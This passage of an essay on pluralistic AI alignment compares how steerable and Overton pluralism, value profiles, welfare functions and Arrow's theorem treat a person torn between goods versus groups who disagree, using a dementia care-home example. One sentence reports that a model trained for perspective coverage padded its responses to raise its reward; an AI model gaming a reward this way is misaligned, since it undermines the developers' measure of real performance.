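A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, for any attribute a in A, its response M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues' examples of attributes include groups with a shared culture, political and philosophical schools, and particular values, so A could contain "Japanese", "utilitarian" and "safety" together.

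A model steered to safety would recommend the care home, and one steered to independence would recommend the house, so each of the two opposed groups has a model that reaches its verdict. But these models represent the groups accurately only if each member cares about a single good. A sister who gives safety a weight of 0.6 also cares about her mother's independence and would ask about the garden room, but nothing would lead a model steered purely to safety to mention it. Neither model reproduces the views of any of the hundred torn people.

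The definition also lets an attribute be a set, such as safety together with independence. This comes closer to describing a daughter torn between the two, but neither verdict follows from both values together, and the set doesn't include weights for them, though Sorensen and colleagues do propose steering models to explicit trade-offs as part of their benchmarks. They also notice a similar ambiguity in populations. They suggest something like Overton pluralism when members of a population disagree about a hard moral question, even though a particular ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to it. Two conflicting values can create the same ambiguity within one person.

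In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how models express two values together. They asked models to answer as someone who strongly or slightly accepts or rejects each value, and a judge model scored the answers by ranking them against reference texts. The effects roughly added up when the values were similar, but models tended to favour one value when the two were opposed. When the researchers told models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, the score for one often fell sharply while the other changed little or rose slightly. They did not test safety against independence, the conflict in the care-home case, but a torn daughter who asks a system to value both equally could easily get an answer that leans towards one, with no indication that it does.

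Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups in a collection of American opinion surveys and used them to predict each group's most common answer. Average accuracy improved modestly, for example from 51.2% to 55.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4. But a profile averaged over a divided group may not describe anyone in it. If fifty people care only about safety and fifty only about independence, their average profile gives the two about equal weight, which would describe a person torn between them.

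*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) models trade-offs inside one person, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values, which include security, achievement and several forms of care for others. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans completed a 57-item questionnaire about these values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 of the resulting profiles to be as different from one another as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and both sides are defensible.

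For each value v, their system multiplies two numbers:

s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

The term u(v) is how highly the user rates value v relative to her average over all 19 values, and r(v) is the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). The system instructs the model to follow the two values with the highest products and to play down relevant values that the user rates below her average. In stronger versions, the researchers also adjust the model's internal activations or train a small add-on for each value.

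They then used rank correlation to measure how closely the order of values in a response matched the order in the user's profile. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What the model receives | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
| The two selected values, with those to play down | 0.372 |
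| The same selection, plus trained add-ons | 0.522 |

In these tests, telling the model which groups a user belonged to brought it almost no closer to her own order of values. Steering a model to a group, such as "American woman", is therefore quite different from steering it to a value, such as "security", even though both fit the definition of steerable pluralism.

A language model did the scoring, and people noticed a much smaller change. On a six-point scale, 51 participants rated the two selected values only 0.19 points more prominent in the personalised responses than in the ordinary ones, though their ratings agreed moderately well with the model's. Both human and automatic raters also found the reasoning somewhat worse with the strongest method.

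The method can work well for a torn daughter. Suppose safety and independence are the only relevant values, and she rates them 5.3 and 4.7 out of 6, with an average of 4.4 across all 19 values. Both ratings are above her average, so the system instructs the model to follow both values. A second daughter gives safety and independence the same ratings but rates most other values more highly, so her average is 5. Independence is now 0.3 below her average, and the system instructs the model to play it down. By their own ratings, both daughters care equally about their mother's independence, but the second daughter's answer will give it less attention because she also cares a great deal about other things.

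The method also assumes that a person's priorities are stable across situations. The relevance scores determine which values count in a given case, but the order of fully relevant values always comes from the questionnaire. Berlin thought people have to set priorities in concrete situations without making them final, so a daughter might put safety first this winter and independence first next summer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not claim to predict what a user will choose, so their method better suits someone who hasn't decided. But a response scores well on their measure for expressing the user's values in the right order, whether or not it mentions what they would lose.

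Conflicts of this kind seem to be common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and found a tension between values in a quarter of those that asked for personal advice. Not everyone who sends such a request is torn, but a system that only identifies which side a user favors will fail to recognize many users who are drawn to both.

### Listing the reasonable answers

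Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues first define two kinds of answer. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or the agreement of significant parts of the population. Developers may add further restrictions, for example on safety. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if

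M(x) = W(x)

The model can satisfy this with several responses or with a single one that combines all the answers.

With fifty people on each side, both verdicts are reasonable, so the Overton window contains "she should move" and "she should stay". A model could answer that some people would choose the care home because the mother keeps falling, while others would keep her at home because she still knows what she wants there. This answer suits the opposed groups because each finds its own view in it and learns why the other disagrees.

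The same answer is less useful to a daughter who is torn because she holds both values herself. It would help her more to hear that she has good reason to care about both safety and independence, that the care home would take away some of her mother's freedom, and that staying in the house would leave her mother at risk of another fall. The answer could add that, whichever she chooses, she can still do something for the other value. This answer also contains both verdicts and the reasons for them, so it is Overton-pluralistic. The definition permits the answer she needs but gives a developer no reason to prefer it to the list of views.

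The window depends on how developers find it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, clustering answers with similar meanings, and polling again to see which clusters have enough support. If the survey offers only two verdicts, both populations produce the same window. If people answer in their own words, the opposed groups will probably produce two clusters, while the torn people might produce a single one, that the choice is painful and both goods matter. A model trained on the torn people's window would come much closer to what a torn daughter needs.

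Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to cover many perspectives without a special prompt. Their method has three main steps:

1. They start from ValuePrism, a dataset that links 218,000 values, rights and duties to about 31,000 situations, and remove or add perspectives until each situation has at least five distinct ones.
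2. They train a smaller model to recognise when a perspective in a response has the same meaning as one in the dataset. Each reference perspective can match only once, so repeating a point in other words doesn't count.
3. The language model writes several responses to the same situation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A response can earn up to 1.5 for covering the reference perspectives, 0.3 for keeping its own perspectives distinct and 0.2 for following the required format.

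The reward for distinctness was necessary because without it, the model kept writing longer responses to raise its coverage. Trained with all the rewards, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100 on how fully its responses expressed the reference perspectives. The untrained version scored 27.3 when simply asked for several perspectives, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked in the same way. On OP-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers with different questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428. The trained model's lead on the first test may therefore come partly from training on the same kind of reference perspectives.

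Fu and colleagues call these references human perspectives, but a version of ChatGPT generated the originals and people only reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. High coverage therefore shows that a response includes perspectives that one language model generated, which aren't quite the same as the views that significant parts of a population hold.

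The data come from ValuePrism, whose entries are considerations that bear on a situation, such as compassion when someone steals bread for a starving child, rather than the views of different people. One person can recognise several of these considerations at once. Fu and colleagues rewrite them as sentences that begin "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation. A daughter's two reasons would then appear as a perspective of safety and a perspective of independence, and a reader might well take them for the views of two groups of people.

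If those were the only two reference perspectives, a response that stated both would earn the full reward for coverage. Adding a closing sentence about what the mother would lose with each choice would not raise its score. The method trains models to include considerations, but a torn daughter already has most of them in mind.

### Two senses of "reasonable"

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable based on the evidence or support for it. Rawls applied the word to people and doctrines, and his test was whether people offer one another fair terms and accept that careful thinkers can reach different conclusions. A view can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

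Rawls would call a group that wants to make its religion compulsory unreasonable, whatever its size. Sorensen and colleagues would count "the state should enforce our religion" as a reasonable answer if a third of the country agreed with it, unless a developer added a restriction that excluded it. They would count "the mother should move" as the correct answer if 97 people out of 100 agreed with it and the agreement extended across people of various backgrounds. The view of the other three would then fall outside the Overton window unless there was suggestive evidence for it. Rawls would still regard the three as reasonable if they treated others fairly, and he would want any law on the subject to be justifiable to them.

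The two tests have different purposes. Rawls wanted to know when citizens may use political power over one another, and a chatbot that lists opinions isn't using such power. A developer who wants to inform users about a debate can sensibly select views by their evidence and support. But a developer who leaves a view out because few people hold it can't cite Rawls to justify this, since he gave popularity no role in deciding who is reasonable.

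Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also deny that popularity should decide. They propose a fixed floor for AI systems, which should pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would allow Overton and steerable pluralism only for trade-offs that respect these limits. Both verdicts about the mother are well within these limits, but a promise that she would be perfectly safe at home would not be, even if most families wanted to hear it. The floor also differs from Rawls's test, because Rawls counted some people with poorly supported beliefs as reasonable.

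For a torn daughter, the more useful part of this discussion is the idea of suggestive but inconclusive evidence. It applies to the reasons for an answer, so it would count both of hers even if nobody else shared them. She doesn't need to know whether opponents are reasonable, because she isn't disagreeing with anyone.

### Whether the field merges the two problems

Research on pluralistic alignment could be criticized for treating conflict among goods and disagreement among people as a single problem. Sorensen and colleagues' set of steering attributes supports this criticism, because it puts groups of people and single values under one definition that other researchers then build on. Their joint citation of Berlin and Rawls in the 2024 roadmap is the most obvious evidence, but it is weaker, because the same sentence cites Thomas Nagel, John Kekes and Joseph Raz for "moral and value pluralism"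 as a separate item from political pluralism. This shows that they were aware of the distinction, although they listed Berlin only under political pluralism.

Kim and colleagues (2026) define value pluralism as the view that there are several irreducible values, then define it for language models as Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. But none of these three requires there to be several irreducible values. Two siblings who each believe in a single good, one in pleasure and the other in self-direction, could use systems of all three kinds. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) discusses choices such as sustainability against economic growth, where individuals and cultures weigh competing goods and reach different valid conclusions, and calls this "the essence of value pluralism". That description would exclude two siblings who weigh safety and independence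 alike and reach the same verdict, even though each is torn between the two values.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe pluralism as concerned with what happens when reasonable people disagree, and argue that Berlin, Williams and the later Rawls all want genuine conflicts of value to remain visible when people deliberate. This account fits Berlin and Williams fairly well, except that the conflicts Williams analysed can occur in someone who disagrees with nobody. It fits Rawls less well, because he expected people to go on disagreeing about religion and morality but asked officials to justify basic laws by reasons that don't depend on those disagreements.

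Other work leaves out one of the problems rather than merging the two. Lecture slides from Stanford motivate pluralistic alignment with Rawls's observation that modern democracies contain incompatible but reasonable doctrines, then discuss how people differ. Kazeev and Phan think the field's central question is whose values an AI system should follow. A daughter torn between her own values can easily answer that question and still not know what to do.

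*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues, also provides evidence against the charge. It notes that communities may hold contrasting values and, separately, that several values can conflict within a single individual. Anwar and colleagues leave open how best to resolve either kind of conflict, but the method they suggest is designed mainly for disagreement between people. It is social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. Their main warning also concerns disagreement, since it is that a few developers might impose their values on society.

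In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish conflict among objectives from disagreement among legitimate stakeholders. For the first, they recommend methods that keep several objectives separate and respect fixed priorities. For the second, they recommend representing different groups and giving them a say. They also tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7% of the responses recognised the problem and handled it suitably. Their distinction is the clearest in these works, but the conflicting objectives belong to the AI system. When a security expert asks for code that could also help an attacker, the system has to balance helpfulness against safety, while the expert may feel no conflict.

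*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of GPT-3, applies an idea about conflict within one person to conflict between cultures. It recommends Nagel's account of value conflict. Nagel asked how someone who recognises several kinds of value can reach a single decision, and he held that no general ranking can settle a conflict between incommensurable values. The paper applies this account to texts whose values differ from the dominant ones in the model's training, so the conflict is between a text from one culture and a model shaped by another. Nagel's categories may still help to describe this conflict, but no single person has to reconcile the two sets of values.

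These examples support the criticism that researchers often justify their work with a claim about goods and then build systems to represent people, but they don't show how common this confusion is across the field. Some of the tools are better than their justifications. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say little about the philosophy of value conflict, yet their system does more for a person with competing values than the systems in papers that cite Berlin.

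In a short talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh criticized the field more broadly, saying that many of the projects she had reviewed were "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism". She argued that without a theory, nobody can say why one approach is better than another, and developers may end up with "pluralistic washings", adding some general perspectives without facing the hard questions about democracy and pluralism.

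Kasirzadeh's alternative separates two levels of decision. At the first, developers decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, how to measure them, and how to combine them or resolve conflicts. At the second, they decide who has the authority to make those choices, and by what process. In the accompanying paper, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she warns that a superficial appeal to pluralism can hide a system that is still monistic. She also denies that there is one correct way to implement pluralism, and proposes "value cards" that would record the choices behind each system.

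The criticism is fair for much of the work from before 2024, but some later projects have moved in the direction Kasirzadeh wanted. In her talk she recommended theories from psychology, including Schwartz's, and both Kim and colleagues and Poole and Jahanbakhsh use his list of values. But a list of 19 values doesn't settle whether they reduce to one, or whether a person who follows one still owes something to another. A developer also can't tell from the list whether two values divide a user from her neighbour or conflict within the user herself. Kasirzadeh put combining values and resolving conflicts into the same step. A value card would be more useful if it listed them separately, because a developer could then see that a system that counts a hundred opinions fairly may still not help a daughter who holds two conflicting ones.

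## Combining goods and combining people with the same formula

The same formula works for combining values and combining people, so it is easy to treat them as a single step. Sorensen and colleagues wrote the formula twice in their 2024 roadmap, which defined both pluralistic benchmarks and pluralistic models.

One kind of benchmark scores a model M on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who wants to rank models chooses a commensurating function f, which turns the scores into one number:

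f(M) = f(o1(M), ..., on(M))

Another kind starts with a jury. Each juror j assigns a utility to a response y to a query x, and a welfare function w combines the jurors' utilities:

w(x, y) = w(j1(x, y), ..., jn(x, y))

Objectives are used to score a whole model and jurors score one response, but the functions that combine these scores otherwise have the same form. Both are examples of scalarisation, which combines several scores into one number so that options can be ranked.

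The simplest way to combine either goods or people's utilities is a weighted sum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on safety and independence, one point of safety counts as much as 1.5 points of independence. With the same weights on two jurors, a point of utility for one counts 1.5 times as much as a point for the other. A daughter weighing safety against independence for her mother can defend her weights by talking about her mother's life, whereas a developer who weights two jurors unequally owes an explanation to the juror who counts for less.

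Equal weights are a natural starting point for people because people have an equal claim to consideration, but that reason doesn't apply to goods. Whether safety and independence "count equally" depends on how much safety the daughter counts as one point, and she could have chosen a different scale.

Sorensen and colleagues admit part of this difficulty. They propose benchmarks that test whether a model can follow different trade-offs on request, and concede that these benchmarks assume that values can be traded off. Many value pluralists believe that values are incommensurable and so can't be traded off. Sorensen and colleagues say that their benchmark, like most of machine learning, is incompatible with that view. They add that jury benchmarks also assume commensurability, and that the values jurors report may not be comparable on one scale.

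The concession is a little too broad, because Berlin recommended trade-offs in concrete situations and denied only that one scale settles every case. The trade-off benchmark uses a set of functions that resembles the set representing a daughter with incomplete preferences. But the benchmark steers the model to one function at a time and adds up the results, while no single function represents the daughter's preferences.

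### Three options and two columns

Take three options with two scores each, out of ten. (The scores are invented.)

| Option | First score | Second score | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average ties A and B for first, while the minimum rule, which ranks options by their lowest score, picks C. Changing the weights in the average never makes C win. With a weight of p on the first score and 1 - p on the second, A gets 1 + 8p and B gets 9 - 8p. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, while C stays at 4. Yet C is on the Pareto front, because moving from C to A or B lowers one of the scores.

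Sorensen and colleagues place the average and the minimum at opposite ends of one family of welfare functions. A parameter α sets how strongly the function counts against inequality:

w = (average of j^(1-α))^(1/(1-α))

At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average. As α increases, low scores matter more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. At α = 0.5 all three options score exactly 4. Below that value A and B win, and above it C wins. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, which is 3 for A and B and 4 for C. The six scores in the table give no reason to prefer one value of α to another.

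The columns can also represent two people. Rosa and Ines are sisters with dementia who will move into the same home, and the scores are how well each would live there. In home A, Ines would score 1 so that Rosa could score 9. Thomas Nagel proposed assessing each result from each person's point of view and choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. The worse-off sister would score 4 in home C and 1 in either of the others, so C is the easiest choice to defend to whichever sister that is.

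The minimum rule is still extreme. It ranks a home where both sisters live at 1.1 above home A, even though choosing that home over A takes almost eight points from Rosa to give Ines a tenth of a point. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out that the rule would have us give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than avert a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. The geometric mean is easier to accept. It also ranks home C first, but it ranks home A above the home where both sisters live at 1.1.

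Now suppose the columns measure safety and independence in one mother's life. Option A is a locked ward, B is her own house without help, and C is her house with a carer who decides much of her day. In the locked ward, the same woman has both the 9 for safety and the 1 for independence. If the ward were best for her overall, the low score for independence would not mean that anyone had been treated unfairly.

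The minimum rule therefore needs a different justification here, based on how the goods combine in the mother's life. Perhaps a life with almost no independence would be miserable for her however safe it was, or perhaps safety does little for her if she can decide nothing. Either would be a good reason to choose C for her, but it may not hold for other people. A mountaineer, for example, can reasonably choose a life with a lot of adventure and very little safety.

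The rule also has to compare a level of safety with a level of independence. Suppose the daughter scores safety out of 100 and changes nothing else, so that A becomes (90, 1), B becomes (10, 9) and C becomes (40, 4). The minimum rule now picks B, and the average picks A. The geometric mean still picks C, because multiplying one column by ten raises every option's result by the same factor. (It needs a meaningful zero instead. Adding ten points to every safety score in the original table would make it pick B.)

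Rescaling only Rosa's scores to go up to 100 would cause the same trouble. But Rosa's and Ines's scores both measure how well a life goes, and someone who knows both sisters can compare their pain, fear and sleep, at least roughly. Safety and independence are different things, and Berlin doubted that they could be measured on a common scale.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls (1999) gave the best-known reason not to treat a society like a single life in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of his 1971 book. He began with the reasoning he opposed. People accept losses now for greater gains later, and they are right to do so, at least when nobody else is affected. A society might likewise accept losses for some of its members for greater gains to others. In this reasoning, an impartial spectator with perfect sympathy would feel everyone's desires as her own, fit them into one system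 and satisfy as much of it as possible.

Rawls thought this was the most natural route to utilitarianism, but a mistaken one because it merges many people into one. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. He held that the right principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing, and a society consists of separate people with separate ends. The mother who moves to the locked ward loses independence but gains safety herself, whereas if Rosa and Ines move to home A, Ines bears the loss and Rosa gets the benefit.

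He did not present this as a refutation of utilitarianism. He allowed that people choosing principles under fair conditions might still adopt some form of it, though he assumed they would not. His argument shows that a formula that works for combining goods within one person's life needs further defence before anyone uses it to combine the interests of different people.

Rawls also gave no weight to the enjoyment people get from seeing others have less liberty, which a utilitarian has to include in the sum. Sorensen and colleagues call the minimum end of their family of welfare functions "Rawlsian", but these functions accept whatever utility a juror reports. A juror who likes a response because it demeans his neighbours would raise its score. Rawls would have excluded that utility and secured everyone's basic liberties before comparing anything else.

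Chappell and Meissner collect several utilitarian replies. Many arguments for utilitarianism don't start from one person's choices. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, and that someone can do this while knowing that people are separate.

Robert Nozick's version of the complaint is that a person who suffers for someone else's benefit isn't compensated. Chappell and Meissner answer that if every loss required compensation, anyone could veto a policy that made them worse off. Most people accept taxes on high incomes to help others, even though those taxes leave some taxpayers worse off. This reply works well against the claim that nobody may ever lose for another's sake, but it doesn't show that Ines should live at 1.

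Refusing to add up small benefits across people can leave everyone worse off. Derek Parfit considered the principle that one more year of life for one person is better than one more minute for each of any number of others. Suppose a community of just over a million people applies this principle once for each member. Everyone gains one year, but they would each have gained about two if the community had chosen the extra minutes every time.

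Some positions fall between adding everything up and looking only at the worst off. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a utilitarianism that adds up benefits but gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, denies that the separateness objection specially threatens theories that judge acts by their consequences.

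These replies defend utilitarianism better than they defend using one formula without asking whether the columns are goods or people. A utilitarian may decide that Rosa's gain outweighs Ines's loss, but he has to be able to say so to Ines. Brink's proposal depends even more directly on the distinction between goods and people, because it gives priority to whoever is worse off, and goods can't be badly off.

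### Tossing a coin

A coin toss between A and B treats Rosa and Ines equally. Each has an equal chance of getting 9 or 1, so her expected well-being is 5, more than the 4 she would get in C. If the sisters cared only about their own expected well-being, both would prefer the toss to C. Chappell and Meissner mention a similar argument for utilitarianism, that people behind a veil of ignorance would accept trade-offs that raise everyone's expected well-being.

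After the toss, however, one sister lives at 1. Under the minimum rule, the coin is better if we compare what the sisters can expect beforehand (5 each), but home C is better if we compare how they end up. The case for a lottery is strongest when people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as one free place in a good home. It is weaker here because home C would spare both sisters the worst outcome. They might also take turns in A and B, if the moves didn't distress them too much.

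If the columns are safety and independence, a coin toss achieves much less. If the toss favors the locked ward, the daughter has no more reason to choose it than she had before, and her mother's independence was never owed a fair chance of winning. The expected scores are 5 and 5, but her mother would actually get either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. The coin may help the daughter stop deliberating, and if both options are eligible, as Raz thought, she does nothing wrong by using it. Chang's commitments are supposed to do more, because they would give the daughter a reason for her choice.

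A person whose own values conflict can still have good reason to toss a coin. Chappell and Meissner describe Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims and feels indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. They think she should be torn, because each victim matters separately, and they argue that a utilitarian can say so. Her own values would then conflict, but a coin toss would still be a fair way to decide because it gives each victim an equal chance to live. The lottery is appropriate because the losing side is a person with a claim, whether one person or a committee is deciding.

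A model that recommends the care home in half of its conversations about the mother effectively tosses a coin for each user. This isn't a fair lottery between the two groups of fifty, because each person decides only for her own mother and the groups don't need a shared decision.

### What disagreement between people requires

For a system that must give one answer to people who disagree, the welfare function leaves four things to settle:

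1. *A population.* Someone has to decide who is on the jury. For a rule about care homes it could be all adults, families who have cared for someone with dementia, or people in the early stages of it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a jury might represent a country, or might amplify particular voices, such as users who face extra harassment in an online community.
2. *Utilities that are comparable across people, or a method that needs no comparison.* If one juror uses the whole scale and another never goes above 6, the average gives the first more influence. Voting avoids this by using only each person's ranking. Another method counts how many people find an option acceptable by their own standards. If Rosa and Ines each draw the line at 3, home C is acceptable to both of them and A and B to one each. If they draw it at 5, nobody accepts C.
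3. *A combining rule.* The table shows how much depends on it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rules can let a majority tyrannise everyone else, and that adding up utilities can give fanatics too much influence.
4. *Someone with the authority to choose the other three.* A developer can compute the result of any rule, but the calculation doesn't make her the right person to pick it.

Estimating the utilities with a separate model of each juror may also require a great deal of data, as Sorensen and colleagues note. They add that grouping jurors, for example by nationality, would reduce the amount. However, a group's average can hide the views of members who disagree with it.

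Engineering helps least with the question of authority. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates whether a system's objective captures what someone wants from whose wants it should serve. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other, so a model can be well aligned with its developer but badly aligned with the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that choosing whose wants to serve is a matter of governance, which needs institutions where the people affected can contest decisions. A daughter torn over her own mother's care doesn't face this question, because she already has the authority to set the priorities.

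*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project that combined goods and people in one operation. Over two years, participants from community organisations helped train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which were reduced in workshops to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. For training, majority voting turned judgments on several criteria into a single preferred image in each pair.

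People favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but neutral verdicts remained common. Mushkani lists several possible meanings of a neutral verdict, including a balanced trade-off and a disagreement that nobody should force into a single preference. A safe but uninviting street could lead to a balanced trade-off, and two neighbours who want different streets could have such a disagreement. The majority vote treats both cases alike. Mushkani is concerned that people who contribute judgments often have no say over the criteria or the rule that combines them, but he doesn't conclude that such training fails.

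### Arrow's theorem for people and for goods

Voting needs no comparison of utilities, but the majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three siblings rank a care home, a flat and their mother's house. The first ranks them care home, flat, house. The second ranks them flat, house, care home, and the third ranks them house, care home, flat. By two votes to one, the care home beats the flat, the flat beats the house, and the house beats the care home.

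The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule takes the rankings of two or more people over three or more options and produces one ranking for the group. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its result is always complete and transitive.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
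3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's strict preferences always prevail.

Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for a good social decision, which also requires knowing things like how badly each person would fare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, using rankings alone is easier to justify in a voting method than in a judgment of which option is best for society. A developer who lets people vote on a system's rules may therefore have to accept Arrow's result and give up one of the conditions, but one who claims to have found the response that serves people best should collect more than rankings.

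The theorem is about lists of rankings, so it applies to goods as well as people. Safety, independence and company can take the place of the three siblings. If the home ranks first for safety, the flat for independence and the house for company, and the second and third choices follow the same pattern as before, a daughter who preferred whichever option won on most goods would end up with the same cycle of preferences.

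But the conditions mean something different when the rankings are by goods rather than by people. A sibling whose preferences always prevail is a dictator, but a daughter who always puts safety first is setting a priority. This wrongs nobody, though it may be a poor way to run a life. She also usually knows more than the order of the options. She can see that the home is far safer than the house and only slightly more restrictive, but Arrow's third condition, applied to rankings alone, excludes that kind of information. Because she is weighing goods rather than counting votes, she has no reason to limit herself to a method designed for voters.

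If her goods share no unit, she can make such comparisons only roughly, and she may be unable to make some of them at all. She could then stop requiring a complete ranking. The philosophers Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one dimension and at least as good in all the others. They think any systematic account of plural values must start from this principle. If the daughter ranked options by it alone, she would satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions but leave A, B and C unranked. That may describe her situation accurately, and she may choose any of the three.

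A legislature could also rank only the options on which everybody agrees, but it would then have no ranking of the laws people argue about, and it would still have to pass one of them or none. Permission to choose any unranked option helps the daughter because she is the one who chooses, but it doesn't settle who in a legislature gets to choose for the rest.

### From one agent to many stakeholders

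In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) borrow Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. They acknowledge that Chang developed the idea for an individual agent or authority, and they reinterpret it for a setting with different stakeholders. In their view, this makes weighing the options "inherently political" because stakeholders have different interests and unequal power.

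One account defines hard choices in the development of an AI system as cases of parity, where people need to deliberate before they can put the options on a common technical scale. Developers should look for these choices at each stage of development and give the people affected ways to object, rather than make the choices for them.

The transfer has a real resemblance behind it, since a divided public can react to a small improvement just as a torn daughter does. In the earlier example, fifty people favour the care home and fifty favour staying. If the home adds the garden room, all hundred agree that it is now a better home, but the fifty who favoured staying still do, so the vote remains 50 to 50. This can happen even if none of them finds the options hard to compare.

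Parity is a relation between options by some standard. A split vote can give the same result as parity without showing that parity holds, because one of the two groups may be right. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, use the example of a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs, and 40% of those whom the system wrongly matched were people of colour. The organisation concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon's researchers replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than they recommended for such a task. Each side had a firm view and neither described itself as torn. They disagreed partly about a question of fact, namely how the system performs at different settings.

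The two situations also need different remedies. The 2020 paper applies Chang's idea that a commitment can create a reason to cases where communities clash and developers have to specify new criteria. But Amazon can't give the Civil Liberties Union a reason to accept a threshold by committing itself to that threshold. In the 2021 version, a commitment is a developer's pledge to stakeholders about how a system will operate. Elson questions whether willing can create reasons, but that doubt doesn't apply to a pledge, which is a kind of promise that others can hold the developer to. However, a pledge isn't what Chang meant by a commitment, and a developer can keep one whose terms were unfair from the start.

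Most of what Dobbe and colleagues recommend doesn't depend on parity. Channels for dissent make sense whenever a system affects people who disagree, whether their options are on a par, one side is mistaken, or nobody can tell. The framework is less useful in the case Chang started from. A daughter who is torn about her own mother can't resolve the conflict by objecting to the developer, because she doesn't disagree with anyone's decision.

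## What preference data can and cannot tell apart

A developer who wants to treat torn people differently from opposed people first has to find out which kind gave the answers. Let p_i be the probability that person i, if asked today, would say that the mother should move. Each of the hundred torn people has p_i = 0.5. In the opposed population, fifty people have p_i = 1 and fifty have p_i = 0.

A researcher can't tell which kind of population she is studying by asking each person to answer "move" or "stay" once, even if she draws people at random from a large population. Each answer has a 50% chance of being "move" in both kinds, so any list of answers is equally probable in both, and no statistical method can separate them.

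If she asks only the original hundred people, they always split exactly 50 to 50 if they are opposed, but do so only about 8% of the time if they are torn. This doesn't help her much, because a 53 to 47 split could come from either another opposed population or a hundred torn people.

### Asking the same person twice

Count "move" as 1 and "stay" as 0, and write m for the average of all the p_i. The variance of a single answer, a measure of how much the answers vary, is m(1 - m), which is 0.25 when m is one half. It has two parts:

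m(1 - m) = mean of p_i(1 - p_i) + variance of p_i

The first part is within-person and reflects how much each person's answers would vary if she answered many times. The second is between-person and reflects how much probabilities differ between people. The equation holds because the first part equals m minus the mean of p_i², the second equals the mean of p_i² minus m², and the mean of p_i² cancels when we add the two parts.

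| Population | Within-person part | Between-person part | Share who change their answer the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All torn (p_i = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| Fifty sure of each answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Fifty lean each way (p_i = 0.8 or 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 32% |

With one answer per person, we can estimate only the total variance, which is 0.25 in every row. A second answer from each person lets us estimate the split. A person changes her answer with probability 2p_i(1 - p_i), so we can estimate the within-person part as half the share of people who change their answers. If 32 out of 100 people change, the within-person part is about 0.16, which leaves about 0.09 for the between-person part.

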